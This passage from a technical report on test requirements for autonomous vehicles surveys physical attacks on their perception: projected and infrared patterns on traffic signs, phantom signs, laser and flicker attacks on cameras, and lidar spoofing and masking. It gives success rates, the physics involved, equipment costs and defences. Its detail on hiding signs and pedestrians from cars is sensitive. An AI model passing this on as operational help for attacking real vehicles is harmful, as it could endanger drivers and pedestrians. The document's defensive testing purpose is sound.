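Each figure is the share of ten runs in which the car ran the sign or hit the pedestrian. The researchers left out speeds at which the simulated car also ran a clean sign. The 10% figure required an extra adjustment to the pattern. The planned braking rate also affected the results. At 35 mph, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 never worked when the car braked at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², it had to detect the sign earlier, and it ran the sign in 20% or 50% of runs, depending on which of two common tracker settings was used.

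The simulation also assumed that frames were independent, randomly keeping or dropping the detection in each one according to the rate measured for that distance. Real misses probably come in longer runs, which would make the tracker more likely to drop the sign, so the 0% for the original attacks may be too low. The simulated car also had no long-term memory of signs, and having one would make hiding a sign harder.

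### When one detection comes too late

The formula for appearing attacks fits a car that displays a remembered sign. It fits braking less well, because the car has to detect the fake sign early enough to react. This would explain why the older posters that Ma and colleagues compared with DiffSign never stopped their simulated car. In outdoor tests, YOLOv3 recognised one of these posters, the SIB pattern, as a stop sign only up to about 15 m away, compared with 30 m for DiffSign.

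*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) reports a closed-loop experiment that supports this. Simulated pedestrians wore T-shirts with a stop-sign pattern disguised as a red camellia. The experiment used SimLingo, the only one of 27 driving agents examined that reliably stops at stop signs and continues when there is none. One pedestrian never made it stop, even though the agent reported more stop signs than pedestrians. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of a larger pattern, never made it stop while they stood still. When they walked alongside the car and stayed in view, it stopped in 5 of 10 runs.

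The difference between standing and walking is unlikely to have arisen by chance, so it supports a limit on how long a fake sign stays in view. The evidence that the optimised pattern added to the effect is much weaker, because an ordinary picture of a camellia, split between two walking pedestrians, stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and plain T-shirts stopped it once.

An attacker who moves with the car isn't limited to a single approach. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives ahead of the victim's car and tries to steer it to a chosen destination by displaying changing patterns on a screen. The physical version uses a small model car and a phone screen. The length of the approach doesn't limit exposure to such attacks, so the requirement has to set a limit in seconds.

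Newer planners that go directly from camera images to a driving path may not produce a list of signs to check, so an attack's success has to be measured by the path or the car's behaviour. *Off the Rails* measured how often such a planner leaves too little time before a possible collision. A simulated physical patch raised this from 4.9% to 22.8% of cases for one planner, DiffusionDrive. On one recorded drive, the collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. Because the planner also caused collisions without an attack, each test run with an attack needs a matching run without one.

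### What the requirement has to fix

The speed range needs a lower and an upper limit. For hiding attacks, the highest speed in the operational design domain is usually the hardest test, because the car has the fewest chances to detect the sign and needs the most distance to stop. Appearing attacks may work better at low speed, because the fake sign stays in view longer. Many physical tests are too slow for either case. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports drives past an altered sign at 10 and 30 km/h, both well below the 25 to 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h) common on US roads with stop signs.

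The shortest detection time that counts depends on the vehicle, so the tester should measure it. The tester can do this with the memory test by uncovering the clean sign for shorter and shorter times, such as 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds, until the car no longer retains it. For a tracker, the equivalent values are H and R, which the manufacturer can supply along with the frame rate. For attacks that move or flash, the requirement should limit the exposure time, and the tester should include exposures just above the measured detection time.

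Hiding and appearing attacks need separate pass criteria. Under a hiding attack, the vehicle passes an approach if it detects the sign early enough to stop and still acts on it at the stop line, even if it misses the sign in a few frames. Under an appearing attack, it passes only if it never accepts the fake sign at a point where doing so would change its driving or its display. A single per-frame threshold, such as "at most 10% of frames wrong", could fail a car that misses a real sign in many frames but retains it from earlier ones, and pass a car that detects a fake sign in only a few frames but then retains it.

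The tester also has to clear the memory between runs, as Ma and colleagues did, or a sign detected in one run could determine the result of the next. Maps and other sensors can also hide a failure of the camera system. No map could have included the temporary signs on the rooftop car park, but on a public road the car's map might include a stop sign that the camera misses. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines several sensors. The requirement should therefore specify which sensors and map data are active. To test whether the camera itself resists the attack, the tester should place the sign where no map shows one.

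## Projected and infrared light on traffic signs

A sticker affects every passing car until someone removes it, but a pattern of light can appear for one car and disappear a second later, leaving no trace. An area ratio is a poor measure of such an attack, because a projector can cover the whole face of a sign with light of any strength. The light's strength relative to the daylight or street lighting already on the sign matters more.

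### Attacker light and ambient light

Lumens measure the total visible light from a lamp, and lux measure lumens per square metre of surface. A projector that spreads 3,000 lumens evenly over one square metre therefore adds 3,000 lux. If the ambient illuminance is E₀ and the attacker adds Eₐ, a surface that reflects a share ρ of the light returns ρ(E₀ + Eₐ) where the beam hits it and ρE₀ elsewhere. The lit part is brighter by a factor of

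(E₀ + Eₐ) / E₀ = 1 + r, where r = Eₐ/E₀.

The table shows the attacker-to-ambient ratio r for 3,000 added lux. Wang, Xie and colleagues measured the sunny figure on their rooftop car park. The sunset figures come from *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020), a study of projections on stop signs.

| Conditions | Ambient light | Ratio r | Lit part compared with unlit part |
|---|---|---|---|
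| Sunny afternoon | 25,000–30,000 lux | 0.10–0.12 | 1.1 times as bright |
| Sunset, clear sky | 400 lux | 7.5 | 8.5 times as bright |
| Sunset, overcast | 40 lux | 75 | 76 times as bright |

The same projector barely changes a sign's appearance in the afternoon but dominates it at dusk. If the red of a stop sign reflects 10% of the light and the white letters reflect 80%, the projected light must be 7 times as strong as the ambient light (r = 7) for red inside the beam to be as bright as white outside it. A 3,000 lux beam reaches that ratio when the ambient light is below about 430 lux.

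Matching the brightness doesn't ensure that the colour matches, because red sheeting absorbs most green and blue light. Lovisotto and colleagues found that most projections on a stop sign came out reddish. A projector can make a shape look dark only by lighting the area around it.

### Visible patterns that hide a sign

Lovisotto and colleagues placed a projector 2 m from a real stop sign 60 cm wide. The projector added about 800 lux at the sign when showing plain white. They recorded how a camera saw different projected colours on the sign, then optimised patterns within that range of colours. They tested the patterns on the detectors YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN and on the two classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked with stickers. They filmed from 1 to 12 m away and up to 30° to either side, and varied the room lighting. The table shows the share of frames in which each network missed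 the sign.

| Ambient light | Ratio r | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Classifier, German signs | Classifier, US signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 6.7 | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 2.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 1.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The attack weakens as the ratio of projected to ambient light falls, but at a different point for each network, so testers can't treat one ratio as safe for every vehicle. Lovisotto and colleagues consider the attack feasible in ambient light below about 400 lux, for example on dark overcast days or near sunset. That limit applies to their projector. If success depends on the ratio, a 3,000 lux beam should work as well in 1,500 lux of ambient light as theirs did in 400.

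They also drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, in about 120 lux. Between 18 m and 7 m from the sign, the attack worked against each classifier in every frame and against each detector in over 77% of frames. They used patterns computed indoors for the same light level, so an attacker could prepare a set in advance. However, a car at 48 km/h needs 26 m to stop on a dry road, so to stop at the sign it would have to brake before reaching the measured stretch.

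Training the classifiers on altered images made the projections less effective and lowered accuracy on ordinary signs by less than 0.4 percentage points. The attack's success rate against the US classifier fell below 1% at every light level. Against the German classifier, it fell from 99.96% to 20.2% at 120 lux, but only from 56.5% to 48.2% at 300 lux. The projections were computed for the original networks, so an attacker who targets the retrained ones may do better.

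### Phantoms and the shortest projection that works

A projector or a screen can also show a sign or a person that isn't there. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues called such images phantoms and showed that two driver-assistance systems of the time, the Mobileye 630 and the one in the Tesla Model X, treated them as real even when they appeared only briefly. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* gives the durations as 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye and 0.42 seconds for the Tesla.

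The Tesla figure is the duration above which the car detected every phantom stop sign in a test with a projector running at 24 frames a second. The car may also have detected some signs shown for less time. For the Mobileye, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues found in *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* that 100 ms was enough and that shorter projections failed. The two Mobileye figures are compatible if the longer one, 0.125 seconds, also came from a 24-frame projector, which could show a sign for two frames (83 ms) or three (125 ms) but nothing in between.

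In the Mobileye experiments, the researchers also tested how size and distance affected detection by projecting speed limit signs onto a white screen and driving towards it at about 25 km/h. The system never detected signs less than 16 cm across, and it detected larger ones from about 5 to 16 m away. It accepted signs in the wrong colours, even black and white, but rejected all seven wrong shapes. The researchers made twenty drives in each hour of the day and found that the attack could work at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night. They recorded the hour but not the illuminance, so another laboratory can't reproduce the lighting or calculate r.

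These tests measured a displayed symbol, whereas *Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) measured what the car did. The researchers put a stop sign into 500 ms of an advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television standing in the road, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped. The attack succeeded at the system level, though in a single demonstration on a closed road.

Nassi's group also proposed a defense that uses separate networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth. It reduced the success rate of phantoms against seven sign detectors from 81–99.7% to 0.01%. The cars and detectors in all these tests are several years old, so the durations are a starting point for testing a current vehicle, which still needs its own measurements.

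A duration limit restricts projections that hide a real sign much more than it restricts phantoms. If a car at 48 km/h can first detect the sign at 50 m and has to brake by 26 m, the projection has to hide the sign for 1.8 seconds. A one-second limit would exclude this attack but still allow every phantom described above.

### Why cameras see infrared light

Human vision ends at a wavelength of about 760 nm because longer-wavelength photons carry too little energy to trigger the pigments in the eye. Camera sensors are made of silicon, in which a photon needs about 1.12 electronvolts to free an electron. Photon energy in electronvolts is roughly 1,240 divided by the wavelength in nanometres, so silicon can respond up to about 1,100 nm. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) reports that typical vehicle camera sensors respond to near-infrared light from 780 to 1,000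 nm, often with a local peak between 800 and 900 nm. This light appears red, purple or magenta in the image, depending on the sensor.

Many cameras have an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor to keep this light out. For a source with a single wavelength λ, the attacker-to-ambient ratio in the camera's signal is

r_cam = Eₐ · ρ(λ) · q(λ) · τ(λ) / S₀,

where Eₐ is now the added irradiance in watts per square metre, ρ the sign's reflectance, q the sensor's sensitivity, τ the share of light that the filter lets through, and S₀ the signal from ambient light. If a filter passes 1% at 850 nm, the attacker needs a hundred times as much light for the same effect, while the visible part of S₀ hardly changes.

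Kühr and colleagues tested this on two classifiers, using one type of sensor with and without the filter. The attack succeeded in all images without the filter and in none with it. With the filter, the classifiers identified the sign with an average confidence of about 93%. One sensor is a small sample, but the result is expected from the physics and doesn't depend on which network classifies the image.

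It is much less certain how many cars lack the filter. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* describes filters as often missing from modern vehicles, including the Tesla Model 3, but cites earlier work for this rather than inspections of its own. Manufacturers have a reason to leave the filter out, since infrared light helps cameras see lane markings and other details in the dark. The infrared experiments described here used separate camera modules, so they don't show how a production car would react.

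### Infrared patterns cast on the sign

In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato and colleagues (2024) used reflections of an infrared laser to make sign recognition fail. According to the later near-infrared study, the equipment cost thousands of dollars, and an attacker could make a classifier mislabel a sign but could not control which wrong label it gave. Laser light produces a grainy speckle pattern on the surface, which Sato and colleagues used to detect the attack.

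Zimmer and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum published the near-infrared study in September 2025 and presented it in February 2026. They used an ordinary infrared lamp, which leaves no strong speckle. Their equipment cost less than $50 and took under a minute to deploy. The lamp lights the whole sign except for a pattern of squares, which an optimiser chooses using only the classifier's output scores. This gives the attacker enough control to make the classifier label a 100 speed limit sign as a 30.

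In the physical tests, the lamp stood 2 m from the sign and the ambient light averaged 1,000 lux. Each result below for a stationary camera is the share of ten patterns that worked, while each result for a moving car is a share of frames.

| Aim of the attack | Indoors | Outdoors | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
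| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any sign read as any other | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected at all | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The car started 30 m from the sign, so these drives cover more of the approach than the visible-light road test did. The results are still per-frame rates. A car that stores every sign it detects could still register the hidden sign, because the attack failed in 14% to 20% of frames.

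In indoor tests, the Bochum researchers also placed the camera 4 to 9 m from the sign, at viewing angles of 10° to 27°. Success rates were at least 90% from most positions, but the attack that raised the speed limit worked only half the time at 5 m in the lane position furthest to the side. Its success rate also fell to between 60% and 70% at 7 m and beyond in the position closest to the sign's side of the road, where the camera picked up more of the lamp's reflection. Headlights made no significant difference. European rules allow them to put at most about 22 lux on a sign 2 m high at a distance of 9 m, far less than 1,000 lux.

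Brighter surroundings require a stronger lamp, as the ratio predicts. A 5 W lamp at 850 nm worked up to 300 lux, and a 12 W lamp at 808 nm gave clearly visible patterns up to 1,100 lux. Above that, the only evidence is from a simulation based on photographs of signs lit with 100 to 6,000 lux.

| Ambient light (simulated) | Stop sign read as a speed limit | Speed limit read as the lowest one | Sign hidden from YOLOv8 |
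|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 76.4% | 96.1% | 100% |
| 2,000 lux | 69.2% | 92.5% | 100% |
| 3,000 lux | 57.2% | 81.4% | 99.2% |
| 4,000 lux | 15.1% | 41.1% | 95.4% |
| 5,000 lux | 1.3% | 4.7% | 84.5% |

The first two columns are for a classifier trained on German signs. Making it misclassify a sign as a particular other sign becomes nearly impossible at 5,000 lux, but hiding a sign from the detector still usually works. So a tester who finds that the harder attack fails in bright light can't assume that the easier one fails too. All of these light levels are far below that of a sunny afternoon.

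Lux is also a poor measure of ambient light in these tests because it excludes infrared. Sunlight contains a lot of infrared and LED light almost none, so 1,000 lux of sunlight masks the attacker's lamp more than 1,000 lux of LED light does. This might explain some of the outdoor failures, although three failures in fifty trials could also be due to chance.

The researchers tested a defence that needs no filter. It counts the separate shapes in the image of a sign, because the squares add many. The defence cut the attack's success rate to about 2% with a stationary camera, but only to 25% from a moving car, where many signs were small in the image.

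### A display mounted in front of the sign

Kühr and colleagues put the light source in front of the sign instead of shining it onto the surface. Their display is a rotating arm with infrared LEDs at 860 nm. It turns too fast for people to see clearly, and a camera records it as a bright disc or as sectors of one. For the whole shape to appear, the exposure has to last at least one rotation:

t_exp ≥ 1/f_rot.

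Lovisotto and colleagues recorded projected colours with a camera that automatically set its exposure to 33 ms at 120 lux and 9 ms at 600 lux. At those exposures, the display would have to turn 30 and 111 times a second, respectively. Exposures in full daylight are much shorter, so Kühr and colleagues tested only indoors and at night.

This display often became more effective with distance, whereas printed stickers tend to become less effective. In front of a 30 km/h sign, a disc 10 cm across fooled two classifiers in almost no frames at 5 m but in every frame at 10, 15 and 20 m. With a 30 cm disc in front of a stop sign, most of ten other networks also read the sign correctly at 5 m but failed at 15 and 20 m. Most of these networks would therefore have passed a test done only at close range. The effect may grow with distance because glare around a bright source shrinks less than the sign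 does as the camera moves away.

When the researchers moved the 30 cm disc away from the places their simulation had recommended, its success rate at 5 m also fell, from 100% to 1.5% for one classifier and from 41% to zero for the other. They then fixed a 15 cm version to the 30 km/h sign and drove towards it five times at up to 10 km/h in an indoor car park. The smaller disc worked in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the classifier and the drive.

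An infrared-cut filter blocks this display but not one that uses visible light. In another test with coloured LEDs, blue, cyan and magenta discs fooled the classifier in every frame at all four distances, while red, green and yellow discs often failed.

### Limits for added light

The ratio r determines much of the attack's strength, but the attacker controls only its numerator, the added light. The requirement should therefore limit the added light and take the range of ambient light from the operational design domain. The test is usually hardest at the dark end of that range. With a limit of 800 lux, r is 6.7 in ambient light of 120 lux but only about 0.03 on a sunny afternoon, so a vehicle tested only on sunny afternoons would pass almost regardless of its weaknesses.

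The limit should apply to light arriving at the sign, because a tester can measure that directly. Lovisotto and colleagues used a projector rated at up to 4,000 lumens and measured its output at about 2,200 lumens. If that output gave 800 lux, the beam covered about 2.75 m², and about 240 lumens landed on the sign. The projector's rated output would have overstated the light on the sign by a factor of about 17. A limit on rated output would also have to specify the beam's width and the distance to the sign, since doubling the distance cuts the illuminance to a quarter. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that a $3,200 projector could put 800 lux on the sign from 7.5 m, and a $44,000 one from 13 m.

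To measure the added light, the tester sets the projector to full white, takes lux readings at several points on the sign, and subtracts the readings with the projector off. This works best after dark, because on a sunny day a thin cloud can change the reading by more than the projector does. The limit should apply to the brightest point, or the attacker could concentrate the beam on one letter.

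A lux meter barely responds to infrared, so the infrared limit has to be an irradiance in watts per square metre, measured with a radiometer calibrated for the wavelength. Specifying a 12 W lamp is not enough, because the wattage doesn't determine how much of the power becomes light or how much of that light reaches the sign.

A screen or a rotating display doesn't light the sign, so the equivalent limit is on luminance, the brightness of the source as seen from the road. A matte surface with reflectance ρ under illuminance E has a luminance of ρE/π, so a white surface that reflects 80% of the light has a luminance of about 760 candelas per square metre at 3,000 lux. Limiting a screen to that value makes it comparable with a 3,000-lux projection on white. For infrared displays, the corresponding limit is on radiance.

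The other limits depend less on the type of source:

| Threat parameter | How to state it | What published tests used |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | Lowest and highest, in nanometres | Visible light; 808, 850 and 860 nm |
| Pattern resolution | Width of the smallest cell on the sign | 1/25 and 1/16 of the pattern's width |
| Duration | Longest time the light is on, and any flicker rate | 0.1 to 0.5 s for phantoms; continuous for projections that hide signs |
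| Emitter position | Distance from the sign and angle from the line between sign and camera | 2 m from the sign, or mounted on it |

On a 60 cm sign, a cell 1/25 of the width is 2.4 cm across, which a camera with a focal length of 1,663 pixels records as a single pixel at 40 m. Finer cells would add little at the distances where the car has to react.

The angle between the projector and the camera, measured at the sign, needs a limit because retroreflective sheeting returns most of a roadside projector's light to the projector, and the car's camera receives only the small part that scatters. An emitter close to the line between the sign and the camera could make the projected light look a hundred times brighter to the camera for the same lux on the sign. Light aimed at the camera and eye-safety limits need separate treatment.

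Before running any infrared tests, the tester should check whether the vehicle's camera responds to the permitted wavelengths by lighting a sign with a plain infrared lamp and comparing images recorded with the lamp on and off. If the images don't differ at the highest permitted irradiance, the tester doesn't need to search for patterns. If they do, the plain lamp also serves as the control, as a blank patch does for stickers. The Bochum researchers confirmed that their classifier still read signs correctly under unpatterned infrared light, so the errors came from the pattern rather than the glare.

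## Lasers and pulsed light aimed at cameras and lidar

Most of the light from a projector aimed at a sign never reaches the camera, because the sign scatters it in all directions. If a matte 75 cm stop sign reflects 80% of the light that reaches it, the irradiance at a camera lens 30 m away is only about 1/7,500 of the irradiance on the sign. Aiming directly at the lens avoids this loss, so a much weaker source can be enough. But the beam has to hit an opening that may be only a few millimetres wide on a moving car, and the timing of the light matters much more than when projecting onto a sign.

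### Irradiance at the aperture

The sensor can only respond to light that enters its aperture, so the limit should apply to the irradiance there. A beam that leaves the emitter with a diameter D₀ and spreads at a full angle φ, in radians, is about D₀ + φZ wide at a distance Z. If its power P is spread evenly over that circle, the irradiance is

E = 4P / (π(D₀ + φZ)²).

The irradiance from a laser pointer depends on distance as well as rated power. For a 5 mW pointer with a 2 mm beam that spreads by 1 milliradian (1 mm per metre), the beam is 52 mm wide at 50 m and the irradiance is about 2.4 W/m². At 10 m, the beam is 12 mm wide and the irradiance is 44 W/m², almost 19 times as much.

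Direct sunlight delivers about 1,000 W/m², but a camera with a focal length of 1,663 pixels spreads the sun's disc over about 190 pixels, or roughly 5 W/m² per pixel. A good lens focuses the laser onto a few pixels, so even at 50 m the spot can reach a sizeable fraction of the sun's brightness. The spot appears at the emitter's position in the image, so the angle between the camera's axis and the emitter determines which part of the scene the attack can cover. Light scattered in the lens can spread the glare further.

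### Rolling shutters

Most camera sensors expose and read their rows of pixels one after another, usually from top to bottom. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which applies the effect by lighting a sign, describes the timing: each row is exposed for a time t_exp, and each row starts one readout time, t_ro, after the row above. A short flash therefore reaches only the rows that are collecting light at that moment, and it appears in the image as a horizontal stripe. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) uses the time the laser stays on, t_on, to control how much of the image it disturbs. The number of affected rows is roughly

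(t_on + t_exp) / t_ro.

Suppose a camera reads 1,080 rows in 30 ms, or one row every 28 microseconds. With a 1 ms exposure, even the briefest flash affects a stripe of about 36 rows. With a 10 ms exposure, as at dusk, the stripe covers about 360 rows, a third of the image. The attacker can't make the stripe narrower than the exposure allows, so a test has to record exposure time along with the laser's settings.

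*Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used this effect against traffic-light recognition. A laser aimed at the camera put a coloured stripe over the traffic light in the image, which could make the software mistake red for green or green for red. The stripe has to appear at the right height, because a one-metre-tall traffic light 40 m away spans only about 42 rows of the example camera. If the camera records 30 frames a second and the laser flashes 30.1 times a second, the stripe moves by about four rows per frame and crosses the traffic light in about ten frames, or a third of a second. The pulse rate relative to the frame rate therefore determines how long the attack lasts, and the duty cycle, the share of time the laser is on, affects how tall the stripe is.

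### Cameras that merge several exposures

High-dynamic-range (HDR) cameras merge exposures of different lengths into one image, which assumes that the light stays the same during all the exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) exploited this assumption in *Lights, Camera, Attack*.

One common way to merge the exposures is to divide each pixel value I by its exposure time Δt and take a weighted average, Ê = Σ(w·I/Δt) / Σw. Steady extra light raises every I/Δt by the same amount, so the exposures still agree. A flash that reaches only exposure k shifts the average by w_k/Σw times the flash's brightness. The software may then darken the whole picture as if the scene had become brighter. If the flash saturates that exposure, the software may discard it, leaving exposures too short to show the dark areas.

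Domeke and colleagues cite 0.8, 6.25 and 50 ms as typical exposure times for one kind of sensor. If a light flashes briefly 120 times a second, a 50 ms exposure always contains about six flashes, a 6.25 ms exposure has about a 75% chance of containing one, and a 0.8 ms exposure has about a 10% chance. The attacker therefore doesn't need to synchronise the light exactly with the camera.

The researchers placed a 2 W flashing light 2 m from seven cameras in a dark room. They used two controls, steady light of the same measured illuminance and flashes at random frequencies. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker than under each control.

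| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45, onn Indoor, Raspberry Pi AI | 0% | 0% |

These percentages overstate the darkening, because both controls brightened the dark room. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 in the clean scene, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under attack, so the attack made the typical frame only a fifth darker than the clean scene. The attack also darkened at least 27% of frames by half or more on the camera without HDR, so HDR's merging of exposures doesn't explain the whole effect.

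Distance and ambient light weakened the attack. On the iPhone, the median brightness change fell from 60.6 units at 2 m to 12.6 at 8 m. It was about 60 units in darkness, 6 at 27 lux and 5 at 239 lux, and even 239 lux is far darker than daylight. In simulations with a 12 W light, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, and by day it stayed below about 8% even at the closest positions.

The eighth camera was a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software OpenPilot. It was in a parked car with the light 3 m straight ahead. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, while the areas around a speed limit sign and a pedestrian only became brighter. OpenPilot normally displayed a blocked path when an object was present, but under attack it displayed no path. This part of the experiment compared the flashing light only with the light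 off, so ordinary glare could also explain the result. A vehicle test also needs the steady-light control.

### How pulses mislead lidar

A lidar calculates the distance to an object as d = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. An echo from 20 m away takes 133 nanoseconds. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that an ordinary lidar can't distinguish its own echo from any other light that arrives while its receiver is active.

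This makes both appearing and hiding attacks possible. A false pulse timed to match an echo from 20 m creates a point at 20 m. Each nanosecond of timing error moves that point by 15 cm, and the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire. Masking doesn't require this prediction, because the attacker sends pulses faster than the lidar does, so one arrives during every measurement and the lidar records a random distance instead of the real one. With a million pulses a second, the false distances range from 0 to 150 m. The points on a pedestrian then scatter along the lines of sight, and the detector no longer recognises a person.

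Many newer lidars fire at slightly random intervals or send pulses in pairs with a varying gap, which helps each lidar recognize its own pulses. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also make attacks harder.

### Old and new lidars in the laboratory

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) compared nine lidars. Earlier studies had tested almost exclusively on the Velodyne VLP-16. On that model, the team could inject more than 6,000 points in a chosen pattern. The points were off by about 10 cm within a frame, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm between frames, corresponding to timing errors of about 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds. No other lidar they tested for this allowed such control. The Velodyne VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so each false pulse created a pair of points at the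 same distance, and the newer models randomized their timing or fingerprinted their pulses.

Masking worked on more models. The table shows the share of real points that disappeared within the affected angle, at a million pulses a second.

| Lidar | Wavelength | Protection | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | 905 nm | None | 78% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | 905 nm | None | 72% |
| Livox Horizon | 905 nm | Random timing | 80% |
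| Intel L515 | 860 nm | Random timing | 91% |
| Robosense Helios | 905 nm | Random timing | 25% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | 865 nm | Random timing | 28 points in total |
| Hesai XT32 | 905 nm | Fingerprint | 2% |

The low figure for the Helios is mainly due to its very tall field of view. Near the middle of that field, where cars and people appear, the attack removed about as many points as on other models. The researchers attribute the Ouster result to not having a laser that matched its wavelength. A requirement that allows only 905 nm lasers would make some lidars look robust just because they use another wavelength.

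Random timing was much better at preventing false objects. Sato and colleagues measured how much each lidar's firing times varied. Expressed as distance, the standard deviation was 1.5 m for the Helios and 110 m for the Leddar Pixell. They used these values to simulate a false car up to 14 m ahead. Without random timing, five detectors trained on the same dataset detected the false car in 80% to 100% of cases. With random timing, their averages fell to between 16% and 34%. But one detector design still reported a car in 90% or 100% of cases when trained on two other datasets. They counted any detection that overlapped the intended position as a success, so a control without false points is needed to check whether the detector reports cars there anyway.

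The ambient light level in these tests is uncertain. The researchers injected about as many points outdoors as indoors at distances up to 10 m, and concluded that daylight has little effect when the optics are good. But they report a daytime outdoor level of 70 lux, which is closer to dusk than to daylight and may be a misprint.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

Aiming at a moving sensor is harder than aiming at one in a stationary test. A 1° error moves the beam by 1.7 m at 100 m. If the emitter is y metres to the side of the car's path and r metres from the car, the direction from the emitter to the car changes at v·y/r², where v is the car's speed. With y = 4 m and a car at 60 km/h, that is 0.3° per second at 110 m and 4° per second at 30 m. A wider beam allows larger aiming errors, but doubling its width reduces the irradiance to a quarter.

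*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) showed that an emitter can be aimed at the lidar on a moving car. On a closed road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. The emitter stood at the roadside 10 m from the pedestrian and began its attack when the car was about 110 m away. Earlier physical tests had covered distances of at most 15 m and approach speeds of at most 5 km/h.

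The researchers made four drives at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and found that the attack was no less successful at higher speeds. They tested the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128, which has a fingerprint. Against the AT128 they used 15 million pulses a second, a rate that had removed every point in the attacked area when the lidar was stationary. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian with no attack and under attack at 60 km/h.

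| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The evidence is strong for the Horizon. Sato and colleagues use 20 m as the braking distance at 60 km/h, which excludes reaction time. A one-second reaction adds 17 m, so the car has to detect the pedestrian from about 37 m away, and the attack hid the pedestrian well past that point.

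The AT128 results are harder to interpret, because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time within 40 m even without an attack. Between 20 and 30 m, the reported 50% success rate is no better than the miss rate without an attack. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 m and probably between 30 and 40 m. At ten scans a second, four drives give only about 24 scans per 10 m, so small differences could be due to chance.

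False objects had fewer points on the road than in the laboratory. Against the older VLP-32c at 60 km/h, the attack injected on average 1,016 points when the false wall was 20 to 30 m away and 248 when it was 50 to 60 m away, compared with 9,711 in the stationary test.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. The vehicle hit an inflatable car at up to 5 km/h when the attack hid the car, and it stopped for a false wall when driving at up to 15 km/h. Both attacks succeeded at the system level, but at low speed and against the older lidar. No experiment here tested a newer lidar on a self-driving vehicle at normal road speed.

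Attacks can also target the vehicle's estimate of its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, wider than a typical lane, in three lidar-based methods. The follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), doesn't depend on the shape of the surroundings, but it assumes that the attacker knows the lidar's scan pattern, so a lidar with random timing may limit it. Tests of these attacks should use position error in metres as the pass criterion, since the vehicle may still detect every object correctly.

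*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes a defence that tries to recover the scene from the full returning signal, because the points themselves are close to random noise during masking. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* describes a chip designed to use only the echoes of its own pulses. It assumes an attacker who may choose any timing and intensity and may know how the defence works, but can't predict the random values chosen for each pulse. A test requirement could adopt this description of the attacker's knowledge almost unchanged.

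### Eye-safety limits as a ceiling

The international standard IEC 60825-1 sorts laser products into classes by how much light a person could receive from them. For a continuous visible beam, the main limits are:

| Class | Highest power | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 0.4 mW for green to red light | Safe in normal use |
| 2 | 1 mW | Safe if the person blinks or looks away within 0.25 s |
| 3R | 5 mW | Low risk, but direct viewing can exceed the safe exposure |
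| 3B | 500 mW | Direct viewing is hazardous |
| 4 | No upper limit | Hazardous to eyes and skin, even after some reflections |

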